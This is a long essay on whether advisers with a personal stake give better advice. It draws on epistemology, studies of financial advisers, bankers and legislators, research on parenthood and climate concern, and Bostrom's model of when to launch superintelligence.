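A stake can affect what an adviser says and how hard she works. Some philosophers think it can also affect whether she knows something, even if her evidence stays the same.

Jason Stanley defended this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In one of his examples, Hannah is driving home on a Friday and wants to pay in a cheque, but the queue at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she decides to come back tomorrow. If little depends on when she pays in the cheque, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If she will miss an important payment unless the money is in her account by Monday, it seems more natural to say that she doesn't know and ought to check, even though her memory is the same in both cases.

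On Stanley's view, a larger stake makes knowledge harder to get. Suppose two geologists have the same data on whether the water above a waste site is safe. The one who lives three hundred miles away might know that it is, while the one who drinks it every day does not. Stanley's view implies that men with more to lose, who Pericles thought gave fairer advice, may know less on the same evidence.

John MacFarlane raised a problem for the view in 2005. Suppose the visiting geologist and a farmer have read the same test results for his well. She has little at stake, so the results are enough for her to know that the water is safe. He has a great deal at stake, so they aren't enough for him. Now she tells him, "The water is safe." People normally gain knowledge when someone who knows a thing tells them. If the farmer does, he has turned evidence that wasn't good enough into knowledge just by asking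 someone with less at stake. MacFarlane called this knowledge laundering. If the farmer doesn't gain knowledge, then an honest adviser who knows something can't always pass that knowledge on by saying it.

Piñeros defends the view in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*. He argues that the objection relies on faulty principles about how people pass on knowledge, that these principles would cause trouble for any theory, and that the correct ones don't let the farmer launder knowledge. On any theory, it seems that a speaker can sometimes tell a listener what she knows without the listener coming to know it. If the farmer had good reason to think the geologist was a liar, he wouldn't learn from her that his water was safe, even if she knew it was and was being honest.

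Many philosophers reject Stanley's view and say that either both people know or neither does, but that the farmer needs to be surer before he acts. On either view, an adviser with little at stake may say "I know" on evidence that would satisfy her but shouldn't satisfy the farmer. If the geologist drank from the well every day, the same words would probably mean that she had checked more carefully. This modestly favours advisers with a stake, but only when advisers give their conclusions without saying how sure they are.

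The geologist can avoid the problem by giving the farmer a probability. Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance that the well is contaminated. One glass of contaminated water would do her 20 units of harm, so her expected harm from drinking it is 1 unit, less than the 2 units from going thirsty for the afternoon. Years of drinking contaminated water would do the farmer 10,000 units of harm, so his expected harm is 500 units, more than the 100 units from having to buy bottled water. If she tells him "5%" instead of "safe", she can drink from his tap and he can order the bottles.

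## Whether having something to lose makes advice better

A geologist who drinks from a well probably checks the water more carefully than a visitor would, but can still be wrong. People who want advisers to have something to lose usually expect a stake both to make the advice more accurate and to change which option the adviser recommends. Either effect can occur without the other.

Suppose half of all possible waste sites are safe. The geologist calls a safe site safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 30% of the time, so she is right about 80% of them. Then she moves to a district where the government is considering several sites. If worry makes her call safe sites safe only 70% of the time, and unsafe ones only 10%, she is still right about 80%, but she approves fewer unsafe sites and rejects more safe ones. If worry instead makes her study the rock longer, she might call safe sites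 safe 95% of the time and unsafe ones 15%, and be right about 90%.

A minister who fears a leak much more than a delay might prefer the worried geologist even if she is no more accurate, but he could get much the same result by telling any geologist to reject doubtful sites.

### Advisers who followed their own advice

Some of the best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two large financial firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The records also show how most of the advisers invested their own money. The advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they sold, and Canadian law didn't oblige them to put their clients' interests first. If the commissions explained their bad advice, we would expect them to have chosen better funds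 for themselves.

The advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. Both groups traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, spread their money too narrowly, and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. Annual fees averaged 2.44% in the advisers' own portfolios and 2.35% in their clients'. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they could have expected from market-tracking investments of similar risk. Over twenty years, C$100,000 grows to about C$321,000 at 6% a year, but to about C$181,000 at 3%.

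An adviser bears the whole loss on his own portfolio and very little of the loss on a client's. Since the same person made both choices with the same knowledge, comparing the two portfolios is a fairly direct test of whether having more to lose leads to better choices, and in this case it didn't. The comparison can't show how the clients would have done with advisers who had no money invested.

There is another possible explanation. An adviser might buy bad funds for himself so that he can tell clients he owns them. If so, Taleb's rule that forecasters should reveal their portfolios would help dishonest advisers to sell. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) tested this explanation in a draft of the same paper, and several results count against it:

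- Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless he chose to show it to them.
- More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They went on chasing returns and buying expensive funds, although they no longer had clients to impress. They even traded more than before.
- Advisers with large portfolios of their own, compared with the sums they managed for clients, had the most to lose by pretending. Their habits matched their clients' more closely than other advisers' did. For chasing returns, the correlation was 0.36 among advisers with the largest relative portfolios and 0.11 among those with the smallest.
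- The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. Someone who bought bad funds only for show would have had no reason to buy worse ones in private.

The advisers therefore seem to have believed their own advice. Aristotle would have said they lacked good sense, and having a stake did not give it to them.

The researchers disclosed interests of their own. Five financial institutions gave C$55,000 in research support to the university where Previtero worked, and Linnainmaa had paid roles at two investment managers. The financial industry might welcome the finding that its advisers are sincere, but it would be unlikely to welcome the finding about how much money they lose. The firms supplied the data in confidence, so outsiders can't easily repeat the calculations, which is a reason to want similar studies from other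 countries.

### Why the losses didn't correct them

Having their own money at stake is also supposed to filter out bad advisers over time, but a shortfall of 3 percentage points a year rarely ruins anyone. In a rising market, an adviser who earns 3% when he could have earned 6% still sees his savings grow, so he won't notice the mistake unless he compares his return with that of an investment he didn't make.

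The Canadian advisers who left the business tended to have few clients. In the 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues estimate that an adviser with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being an adviser a year later, compared with 81.2% for one with five or fewer. Clients did little to reward good judgement. Advisers who bought costly, poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than others, so this kind of filter selects for skill at attracting clients.

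The job may also attract people with mistaken beliefs about investing. Someone who thinks the best plan is to buy an index fund and leave it alone has little reason to make a career of recommending funds, so people who believe they can beat the market are more likely to take the job. Some of the advisers in the data had been clients first, and they were already chasing returns then.

Looking at an adviser's own portfolio, as Taleb recommends, can still be useful, although it shows only what the adviser believes, and the client has to work out whether he is right. When the researchers ranked advisers by how well their own investments had done, clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of the bottom tenth. A client choosing an adviser can't know those results in advance, but he can look at the fees the adviser pays. Advisers who paid the highest fees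 on their own investments had clients who paid about a quarter of a percentage point a year more than clients of advisers who paid the lowest.

### Trades that served only the adviser

Sincere advisers can still respond to money. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft based on a different sample, examines funds that charge clients for leaving early. The charge typically falls from 5% to zero over seven years. The adviser earns about 5% when the client buys, then 0.5% of the investment each year. After the seven years, he can move the client into another kind of fund that pays him 1% a year. On a C$10,000 investment, this raises his annual income from C$50 to C$100.

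In an ordinary month, clients sold between 1% and 2% of the funds they still held. Sales jumped at exactly seven years, when the charge expired. Clients might have been waiting for that date because they needed the money or wanted a different investment, so the researchers looked at what happened after the sales.

| | Sales at seven years | Sales in other months |
|---|---|---|
| Client bought another fund | 88.5% | 70.9% |
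| If so, the new fund was of the same type | 87.6% | 37.5% |

Most of these clients had swapped one fund for a similar one. The swap raised the adviser's income but brought the client no obvious benefit, so the researchers concluded that these trades served only the adviser.

Conflicts of interest changed some recommendations but explained little of the overall pattern. Differences in what advisers earned accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in how much their clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own habits raised that to 11.2%. In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicted advice would gain American retirement savers about one percentage point a year. If Canadian clients had gained as much, they would still have been about 2 points behind.

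Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out larger conflicts of interest elsewhere. A firm could hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds and let them give honest advice that happens to suit the firm. The Canadian firms didn't select advisers this way. Their advisers were franchisees, and the firms checked only that they met the regulator's licensing requirements. But a minister might face a similar problem, since a drilling company that wants a site approved doesn't have to bribe a geologist if it can find one who already thinks the rock is sound.

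### Bankers who bought houses

The 2008 financial crisis provides a second test. Many people think bankers knew the housing boom would end badly and carried on because others would bear the losses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked what the bankers did with their own homes.

They took the names of middle managers from the public attendance list of a 2006 conference for people who bundled mortgages into securities and traded them. They then traced each manager's home purchases and sales through public records. For comparison, they did the same for lawyers who didn't specialise in property and for share analysts who worked at similar firms but didn't cover housebuilders. The analysts were a useful comparison because they had also received large bonuses in the boom, which might have tempted them to buy bigger houses.

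A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold before prices fell in 2007. Since moving house is expensive and nobody can time a crash exactly, Cheng and colleagues also looked for a weaker sign of foresight, not buying more property between 2004 and 2006. They found neither sign. The managers bought second homes and swapped their houses for more expensive ones, especially in southern California, where the boom was wilder than around New York. Prices in Los Angeles then fell by more than 40% from the end of 2006 to the end of 2011, so somebody who bought a typical $1 million house there at the peak would have lost over $400,000. The managers' homes did significantly worse as investments than those of the lawyers and analysts.

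The managers had much of their wealth in their houses and worked with the relevant market every day. Like the geologist choosing between two sites, they had enough at stake to make study worthwhile, and they presumably studied the market a great deal. But they seem to have shared a mistaken assumption when they did.

Cheng and colleagues couldn't see everything the managers owned, so some may have protected themselves by betting against housing companies. Lenders also made their riskiest loans outside the managers' own neighbourhoods. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, in which case a stake couldn't have helped, but it is hard to see why the managers should then have done worse than the lawyers.

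### Bank chiefs with the most to lose

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives had more to lose, and some evidence that those banks did worse.

The August 2010 version of Fahlenbrach and Stulz's paper covers 95 banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth more than eight times his pay for the year. The researchers measured how much each chief executive's wealth depended on his bank's share price. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less over 2007 and 2008, and its return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) was 10.5 points lower in 2008.

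The chiefs didn't sell their shares before or during the crash, so they lost money along with other shareholders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that the chiefs took risks they wrongly believed would benefit shareholders.

This doesn't prove that the shareholdings caused the losses. Some of the chiefs may have been overconfident, like the executives Taleb and Sandis mention, and held large stakes because their judgement was bad.

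Other researchers still blame pay. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* contrasts Fahlenbrach and Stulz's conclusion with the hypothesis that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at long-term shareholders' expense. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a chief executive sells $100 million of shares during the good years and then loses $60 million on the rest in the crash. Despite that loss, he has still made money from the risky years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's check for sales in 2007 and 2008 wouldn't detect money he had taken out before then.

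Perfectly aligning a bank chief executive's interests with the shareholders' would still leave out the public's. In 2006 these banks had on average about $7 of shareholders' capital for every $100 of assets, excluding assets such as goodwill. Suppose a bank with $100 of assets, $7 of capital and $93 of insured deposits takes a gamble with equal chances of gaining $10 or losing $20. The gamble loses $5 on average, but the shareholders gain $1.50 on average because they either gain $10 or lose only their $7. The deposit insurer pays the other $13 half the time. A chief executive who shares the shareholders' stake will recommend the gamble, even though he has a great deal to lose, because the insurer bears most of the potential loss.

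### Experts who do better for themselves

In other trades, people do choose better when the result is their own. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008), cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that American estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. The commission probably explains this. If waiting another fortnight would raise the price by $10,000, an agent on a 1.5% commission gets $150 of the increase on a client's house and all of it on his own. He knows how to get the better price either way, so giving him a larger share of it should improve his advice.

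The same draft reports two studies of American workplace pension plans. Dvorak (2015) found that consultants offer their own employees much the same plans they design for clients. But according to Linnainmaa and colleagues' 2015 draft, the funds found only in the clients' plans cost more. Here, too, the consultants apparently knew which funds were cheaper.

Knowledge can improve choices even when the stake stays the same. Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) found that pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands when a cheaper store brand is available. Pharmacists pay for their own aspirin like everyone else, so they have no more reason to avoid wasting money on it, but they know more about it. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) likewise reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than mortgage-securities managers did.

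These cases suggest that a stake helps most when an adviser already knows the better option and might otherwise keep it from his client, as the estate agent does. It could also help if he could find the better option with more work, but the Canadian advisers didn't think there was anything to find out. Whether a minister should make a geologist share the losses therefore depends on the mistake he is worried about. It is a sensible remedy if he suspects she will hide a crack in the rock, but it won't do much about a crack that her whole profession has misunderstood.

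### Fathers voting on the draft

Pericles wanted advisers with sons because he expected them to judge a war differently. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) tested a very similar idea on the US Congress, using votes on conscription (the draft) from 1917 to 1974, which covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. A vote is a decision, not just advice, but it shows which course a legislator favoured.

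McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators who had a son of draft age with those who had a daughter of the same age, controlling for how many children and how many sons each had. A child's sex is close to random, whereas parents and childless people differ in age, religion and much else, so simply comparing those two groups would be misleading. The study's main sample has 140 votes, 2,287 legislators and 5,737 children. The researchers separately analysed 37 votes on changing the age limits.

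Legislators supported conscription 58% of the time, and having a draft-age son lowered that support by 7 to 11 percentage points. In a separate estimate, siding with the president's party mattered about as much, at 11 points. The true effect of exposure may be larger, because legislators in the comparison group with grown-up daughters may have sons-in-law whom the army could draft.

The age limits allowed a second comparison. Among legislators with one son, those whose son had just passed the upper limit were about 19 points more likely to support conscription than those whose son was just below it. McGuirk and colleagues found no difference when they made the same comparison for legislators with one daughter.

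They also followed the same legislators over time. One year after a legislator's youngest son became too old for the draft, the legislator was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support it than just before. Support stayed higher for at least three years. Since each legislator's party and general outlook presumably changed little in that time, this is good evidence that the son's exposure to the draft caused the difference.

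The effect is large given how small the risk was. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle. A legislator might also worry about injury, or about having to ask for favours to keep his son out of combat.

Exposure clearly changed how these legislators voted, but we can't say it improved their votes without knowing how they should have voted.

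### Counting the costs or protecting a son

The votes that McGuirk and colleagues found are consistent with two interpretations. A follower of Pericles could say that legislators without draft-age sons had given too little weight to the danger to other people's sons, and that the fathers of draft-age sons weighed it properly. A critic could say that those fathers were putting their own families ahead of the country.

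McGuirk and colleagues also examined whether exposed fathers had learned something. A legislator with a son at risk might read more about what war does to soldiers and come to oppose conscription on principle. If so, he should still oppose it after his son turned 31. Most of the change in votes disappeared too quickly for that, so they concluded that the fathers were acting from self-interest.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show whether self-interest led to better votes. Pericles' argument doesn't depend on fathers being unselfish. In the invented city where nine men in ten had sons, a selfish father gave good advice because he was typical of the citizens. Whether a legislator with a stake in the outcome voted better for it likewise depends on how typical he was of the people he represented.

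Across the votes studied, about 26% of legislators had a son of draft age. McGuirk and colleagues calculate that if every legislator had had one, Congress would have reversed 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority favoured conscription, including votes against ending the draft in 1970 and against leaving south-east Asia in 1971. But if about a quarter of voters also had a draft-age son, a Congress in which every member had one would have given the risk far more weight than the public did. The calculation is therefore good evidence of how much exposure mattered, but not of how many of the 30 votes were mistakes.

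Election results give some indication of voters' views. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the time of Korea and Vietnam, conscription had become unpopular and this disadvantage had disappeared. Judged by voters' wishes, having a draft-age son put a legislator at odds with the public in 1917 and roughly in line with it in 1970. But voters can be wrong too, and in 1917 the government was using censorship and propaganda to keep them in favour of conscription.

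Two kinds of data could help separate the two readings. The first is the share of families in each district with a draft-age son, since an exposed legislator from a heavily exposed district was speaking for his neighbours as well as himself. The second is the votes of legislators whose sons were of draft age but medically unfit to serve. These legislators would have watched their sons' friends leave for the war while their own sons were safe from the draft. If they voted like the exposed fathers, the cause was probably that fathers of draft-age sons noticed the harm war does to young men in general. If they voted like fathers of daughters, the cause was probably the danger to the exposed fathers' own sons.

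Votes on exemptions would also be useful evidence, because a legislator who wants to spare his own son can support an exemption for students and then vote for the war. McGuirk and colleagues left most such votes out of their main analysis because an exemption could help one man while making it more likely that the army would take another. But they found that when Congress voted on changing the age limits, legislators with sons who would move in or out of range were about 11 percentage points less likely to take the side that favoured conscription. That fits private interest fairly well, though a defender of Pericles could still argue that some legislators should be considering men of that age.

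### When the result comes too late

All of these people learned fairly soon whether they had been right. The Canadian advisers could check their returns every month, and the bank chiefs knew within two years. The geologist who advises on a waste site will never find out. If years of losses didn't change the advisers' minds, losses that nobody alive will suffer are unlikely to do more to improve the geologist's advice.

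The failures in finance may still make stakes look less useful than they are. Thousands of professionals compete to find underpriced investments, so an adviser who studies for another month is unlikely to find one they have missed. A geologist, however, can learn something new by drilling where nobody has drilled before. If a deposit or a bonus persuades her to take more samples, she may well give a better forecast of how fast copper will corrode. This is true even if the leak would come long after her death, provided that the government can check how carefully she did the work.

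She can't learn from more sampling whether people will be drilling there in the year 7000. On that question she is more like the mortgage managers in 2006, who shared their colleagues' assumptions and couldn't test them until it was too late. People who choose to work on the distant future may also share assumptions that drew them to the subject, much as believing that the market can be beaten draws people into selling funds.

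The fathers who voted on conscription were responding to a danger that would reach one particular son within a few years, and most of the response faded after the danger had passed. People may care about their descendants in other ways, but the study of those votes can't show that they will weigh a leak in the year 7000 as the fathers weighed the draft.

Exposure can still affect advice about the distant future, because a decision about the year 7000 also has effects next year. The grandmother whose grandchildren live in the valley can expect decades of lorries, drilling and falling house prices. That gives her the same reason to oppose the site whether its canisters will last 500 years or 50,000, so the minister can't tell from her opposition how long they will last.

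## How far into the future a personal stake reaches

The grandmother in the valley has a stake in the next few decades, but the canisters must last 10,000 years. A rule that only people with a stake in that period should advise on it makes sense only if some people have such a stake and others don't. No adviser's health, savings or grandchildren will be at risk thousands of years from now. An adviser's more distant descendants could be, and Pericles' test would presumably favour people who are likely to have them.

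### The arithmetic of descent

A child inherits half of her genes from each parent, so the share that comes from any one ancestor halves on average with each generation. A grandchild carries a quarter of her grandmother's genes and a great-grandchild an eighth. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the expected share is 1/1024, less than 0.1%. Parents pass on DNA in long pieces, so by then many descendants will have none of that ancestor's DNA, and others will have more than the average.

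The number of descendants can grow as fast as each one's share of the ancestor's genes shrinks. If everyone in the family has two children, a woman will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Each has a 1/1,024 share of her genes, so their shares add up to one full set, the same total as for her two children.

A childless woman can match a mother's genetic stake in the future through her brothers and sisters. A niece or nephew shares a quarter of her genes on average, and a child would share half, so four nieces and nephews equal two children. If those four and their descendants have two children each, her total stays the same in every later generation. If the eighty-year-old geologist has two brothers with two children each, her genetic stake in the year 2326 is as large as that of a mother of two and twice that of a mother of one. A rule based on descent would therefore have to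 let her advise.

### Everyone's ancestor or no one's

A family can't keep doubling every generation for long, because after 33 generations, or about 1,000 years, a woman would have 8.6 billion descendants, more than the number of people alive today. Long before that, some of her descendants will have had children with one another, so the same person descends from her through several lines.

If people chose partners at random from the whole world, everyone would have a common ancestor only about 1,000 years back. But most people have children with someone who lives nearby, and some groups live far from any others. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built models that allow for both, and everyone alive still turned out to have a recent common ancestor, perhaps within the last few thousand years. Zimmer (2004), in *More on Common Ancestors*,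 gives a figure of 2,300 years. Some readers doubted that isolated peoples could share such a recent ancestor. Olson replied that nobody has to migrate far, because it is enough if someone occasionally has a child with a person from the next village.

Anyone who lived before a somewhat earlier point is an ancestor of either everybody alive today or nobody alive today. According to the genealogy site Humphrys Family Tree, about 60% of the people in an ancient population who had children are ancestors of us all, and the other 40% have no living descendants.

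If populations keep mixing at least as much as they have in the past, then by perhaps the year 7000 a woman who has children today will be an ancestor of everyone alive or, if her line has died out, of no one. This prediction could fail if some group cut itself off completely, as settlers on another planet might.

This changes the position of the grandmother, who wants the waste to go to the coast because her grandchildren live in the valley. If the canisters leak in the year 7000 and she has any descendants, they will live on the coast as well as in the valley. The people who live on the coast today could say the same about their own descendants. Over several thousand years, ordinary marriage has much the same effect as Plato's plan to hide from his guardians which children were theirs.

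The geologist is in nearly the same position as the grandmother. If the geologist's brothers' lines survive, everyone in the year 7000 will descend from her parents. The grandmother will be their ancestor and the geologist their very distant aunt. If there are still 8 billion people, each will carry on average less than one letter of the grandmother's DNA. It is hard to see why that should make the grandmother's advice better than the geologist's.

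### What genes leave out

People don't love each other in proportion to the genes they share. A father may love an adopted daughter, who shares none of his genes, far more than a nephew, who shares a quarter of them. A teacher with no children may do more to shape the next generation than many parents. Someone's genetic ties to future people therefore don't determine how much they care about the future.

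Affection usually depends on knowing someone, though, which limits how far into the future it extends. The grandmother may live to hold a great-grandchild born in 2030, who could live until about 2120, but she will never meet anyone who lives much later than that.

A grandmother may have a stake in the distant future because she cares about her children, who will care about theirs, and so on. The size of that stake depends on how much weight each generation gives to the next. Suppose every parent gives a child's welfare 90% of the weight of his or her own, and the child's welfare depends in the same way on the next generation's. The weight falls to 35% after ten generations and to about one 40-millionth by the year 7000, which is about 166 generations away. If the grandmother cares more than that about people in the year 7000, it is probably because she cares about people in general, as a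 childless woman can.

### Whether parents worry more about the future

Surveys comparing parents with non-parents have had mixed results. According to *The threat posed by climate change* (2024), Germans aged 43 to 90 worried equally about the climate whether or not they had children. But in Britain, the public health research unit PH-PRU (2024) found that parents were more concerned than non-parents and more strongly preferred policies that protect future lives. Neither comparison shows whether having a child changes people's views, because those who become parents may already have differed from those who don't.

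Studies that follow the same people before and after a birth are better evidence. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) used a British survey of 18,176 people, of whom 1,656 had a child between the first and last interviews. It looked for changes in three attitudes and eleven habits. After a birth, parents became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to use public transport and to share car journeys. First-time parents who were already worried about the environment became slightly keener to live more sustainably, but their habits didn't improve.

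Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, followed 23,027 New Zealanders over seven yearly surveys, during which they had 1,522 children. Participants answered six questions about whether climate change is real, whether humans cause it, and what they had done or would do to protect the environment. None of the six answers changed significantly after a birth. First-time parents seemed a little more likely to accept that climate change is real, but this result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

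These surveys covered only the first few years after each birth, when parents are short of sleep and time. *From parenthood to planet care?*, by Gundula Zoch and Nicole Kapelle, uses German surveys from 1984 to 2020 to follow parents for up to ten years after a birth. In the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns?*, Zoch says that parents were slightly less concerned around the time of the birth because caring for a newborn changed their priorities. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, fathers later worried more about the climate than before, while mothers worried considerably less. Graduates were more concerned once their children reached primary school. Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025) used the same German surveys and found no significant overall link between environmental concern and becoming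 a parent.

The New Zealand sample included only about 400 first births, so it could have missed a modest effect. Parents might also express their concern by voting or campaigning, which the British survey didn't ask about. Still, a child born in 2015 will probably live to experience the climate of 2080. If becoming a parent has so little effect on concern about 2080, there isn't much reason to expect it to affect concern about the year 7000. The legislators with draft-age sons responded much more strongly, but the draft was a much nearer danger.

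Asking people to think about the future seems to influence them more than having children does. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Afterwards they gave more to an environmental charity and were more willing to change their habits. In another experiment, people judged the risk from asbestos more harshly when they imagined being a parent, but having children at home seemed to make no difference.

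### Scheffler on a world without successors

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that almost everyone has a stake in humanity's future, with or without children. By "afterlife" he meant other people's lives after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist would see little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years.

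Readers might be horrified only because the asteroid would kill people they love. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born but everyone's friends and children can live out their lives. He expected that people would still despair and would take less pleasure even in music, books and good food.

He concluded from this that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of people they love. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and most people live contentedly with that knowledge. They would be much less content if they knew that nobody would come after them.

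If Scheffler is right, the geologist has a stake in the future because of her career. She has spent fifty years adding to a science she expects others to continue, and if humanity ended soon after her death, much of that work would lose its point. A mother of three or a childless musician could lose something similar.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected, in a commentary published in the same book, that people value many things for their own sake. A friendship, a piece of music or the solution to a hard problem can be worth having even if nobody remembers it. Scheffler replied that valuing something for its own sake doesn't make its value independent of everything else. A person may enjoy a conversation for its own sake and still find it spoiled if the other person wasn't listening. Scheffler agreed that some things would still matter in a world without successors, but expected fewer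 of them than Frankfurt did.

Scheffler seems right that cancer research would feel less worthwhile if people knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths, and Frankfurt seems right that friendship would still matter to them. Nobody has lived with that knowledge, so neither can prove how most people would feel.

It is also unclear how long humanity must survive for people's work today to be worthwhile. Astronomers expect the sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and hardly anyone gives up work because of it. A cancer researcher may need humanity to last another few centuries for her work to be worthwhile, but it would still be worthwhile if she knew that humanity would die out in the year 7000. Scheffler's argument therefore gives her a strong reason to care about extinction this century, but a weaker one to care about a leak 5,000 years from now.

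### Forty years or a thousand

An adviser who wants to live as long as possible may want something bad for future generations. Suppose someone with 40 years left can accept an 80% chance of living another 1,000 years and a 20% chance of immediate human extinction. If she counts only her own life, she should accept, because she would live 800 more years on average instead of 40.

Being a mother might not change her mind. Suppose she has a daughter with 70 years left, who would also get 1,000 years, and she values her daughter's life as much as her own. Together they would have 110 years if she refuses and an average of 1,600 if she accepts. People who would have been born later lose from this gamble. An adviser who already expected to live for 1,000 years would refuse the offer, because she would lose 200 years on average. In this example, only the adviser who will soon die has a reason to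 gamble with everyone's future.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this sort of reasoning to artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it might cure ageing and reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

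(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting has a cost too. But a patient may do better to wait if surgeons are improving. In his basic model of timing, a person's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ now and *m*₁ after a successful launch. The chance of disaster starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The launch date that gives the person the most expected years is

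(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years from now, or immediately if that comes out negative. With a 50% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, the best date depends heavily on how long a person has left.

| Years the person has left | Best time to launch | Chance of disaster at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | now | 50% |
| 40 | in 9 years | 19% |
| 70 | in 14 years | 11% |

Someone who mainly wanted humanity to survive might wait until the risk had fallen to 1%, which would take about 37 years. The eighty-year-old geologist would almost certainly be dead by then. If she advised purely in her own interest, she would recommend launching now, despite a 50% risk of extinction. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

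Bostrom thinks love for younger relatives would make old people more patient, but that young people who love their parents and grandparents would want to hurry, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. His analysis counts only people who already exist, and he says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests that people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but not if humanity dies out. A woman who thinks of her descendants as a continuation of herself therefore has more to lose from the gamble. In the first example, she should refuse the offer if she values humanity's survival at more than 3,800 extra years of her own life. If she counted each descendant's 80 years of life in proportion to the genes they shared with her, and everyone had two children, each generation would be worth 80 years to her. She would then refuse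 only if she counted about 48 generations, or 1,400 years, of descendants. An aunt with four nieces and nephews would get the same result.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out what people want. Häggström cares about future generations, and he expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life at even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström says he is 58, so he has fewer years left than Bostrom's average person and, by Bostrom's calculations, more reason to hurry. His example shows that an adviser's stake doesn't always determine his advice.

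Other critics made a similar point in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. One argued that people alive today care whether humanity continues, so a calculation of their interests should include that. Another asked how anybody could test this, since people are having fewer children and governments focus mostly on the living. A critic cited nuclear waste policy as evidence that governments do plan for people who don't exist yet. Bostrom answered that they spend far less on it than on amenities for people alive now.

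Spending is a poor test of how much people care, because burying waste safely may cost less than running hospitals. But the critics are right that leaving out concern for posterity can reverse the answer. In the first example, a childless woman should accept the gamble if she counts only her own years, but refuse it if she values humanity's survival highly enough.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

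Some Japanese economists have tried to change group decisions by asking a member to speak for future people, an approach they call future design. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested it with groups of three, who chose between taking more money and leaving more for later groups. In a game like this, a group might choose between $36 and $27, knowing that taking $36 would reduce both of the next group's options by $9.

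In some groups, the researchers asked one member to represent the later groups in the discussion. With a representative, 60% chose the option that was better for the later groups, compared with 28% without one. The representatives had no financial stake in what happened to the later groups.

Researchers have also tried this outside the laboratory. In 2015, residents of the town of Yahaba discussed plans for 2060. Some spoke as themselves, while others imagined living in 2060 and having to deal with the results. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported that the second group gave more priority to difficult projects that would take a long time to bring benefits.

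These results count against the view that only people with a stake will press the interests of later generations. The representatives did so because they were asked to, much as a lawyer argues for a client whose prison sentence she won't serve. They may partly have been trying to please the researchers, but a government that appoints trustees for future generations also tells them what it wants them to do.

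Unlike a minister, the laboratory groups knew exactly how their choice would affect the people who came next. The residents of Yahaba had to guess what people would want in 2060, and somebody speaking for the year 7000 would know much less.

The minister could ask the geologist to speak for people in the year 7000, and she could do it well even though she has no children. But he would then need someone else to tell him whether the site is safe. She would be arguing for the people most at risk from a leak, so he should expect her to stress the dangers whether they are large or small, and he would learn less from her warnings.
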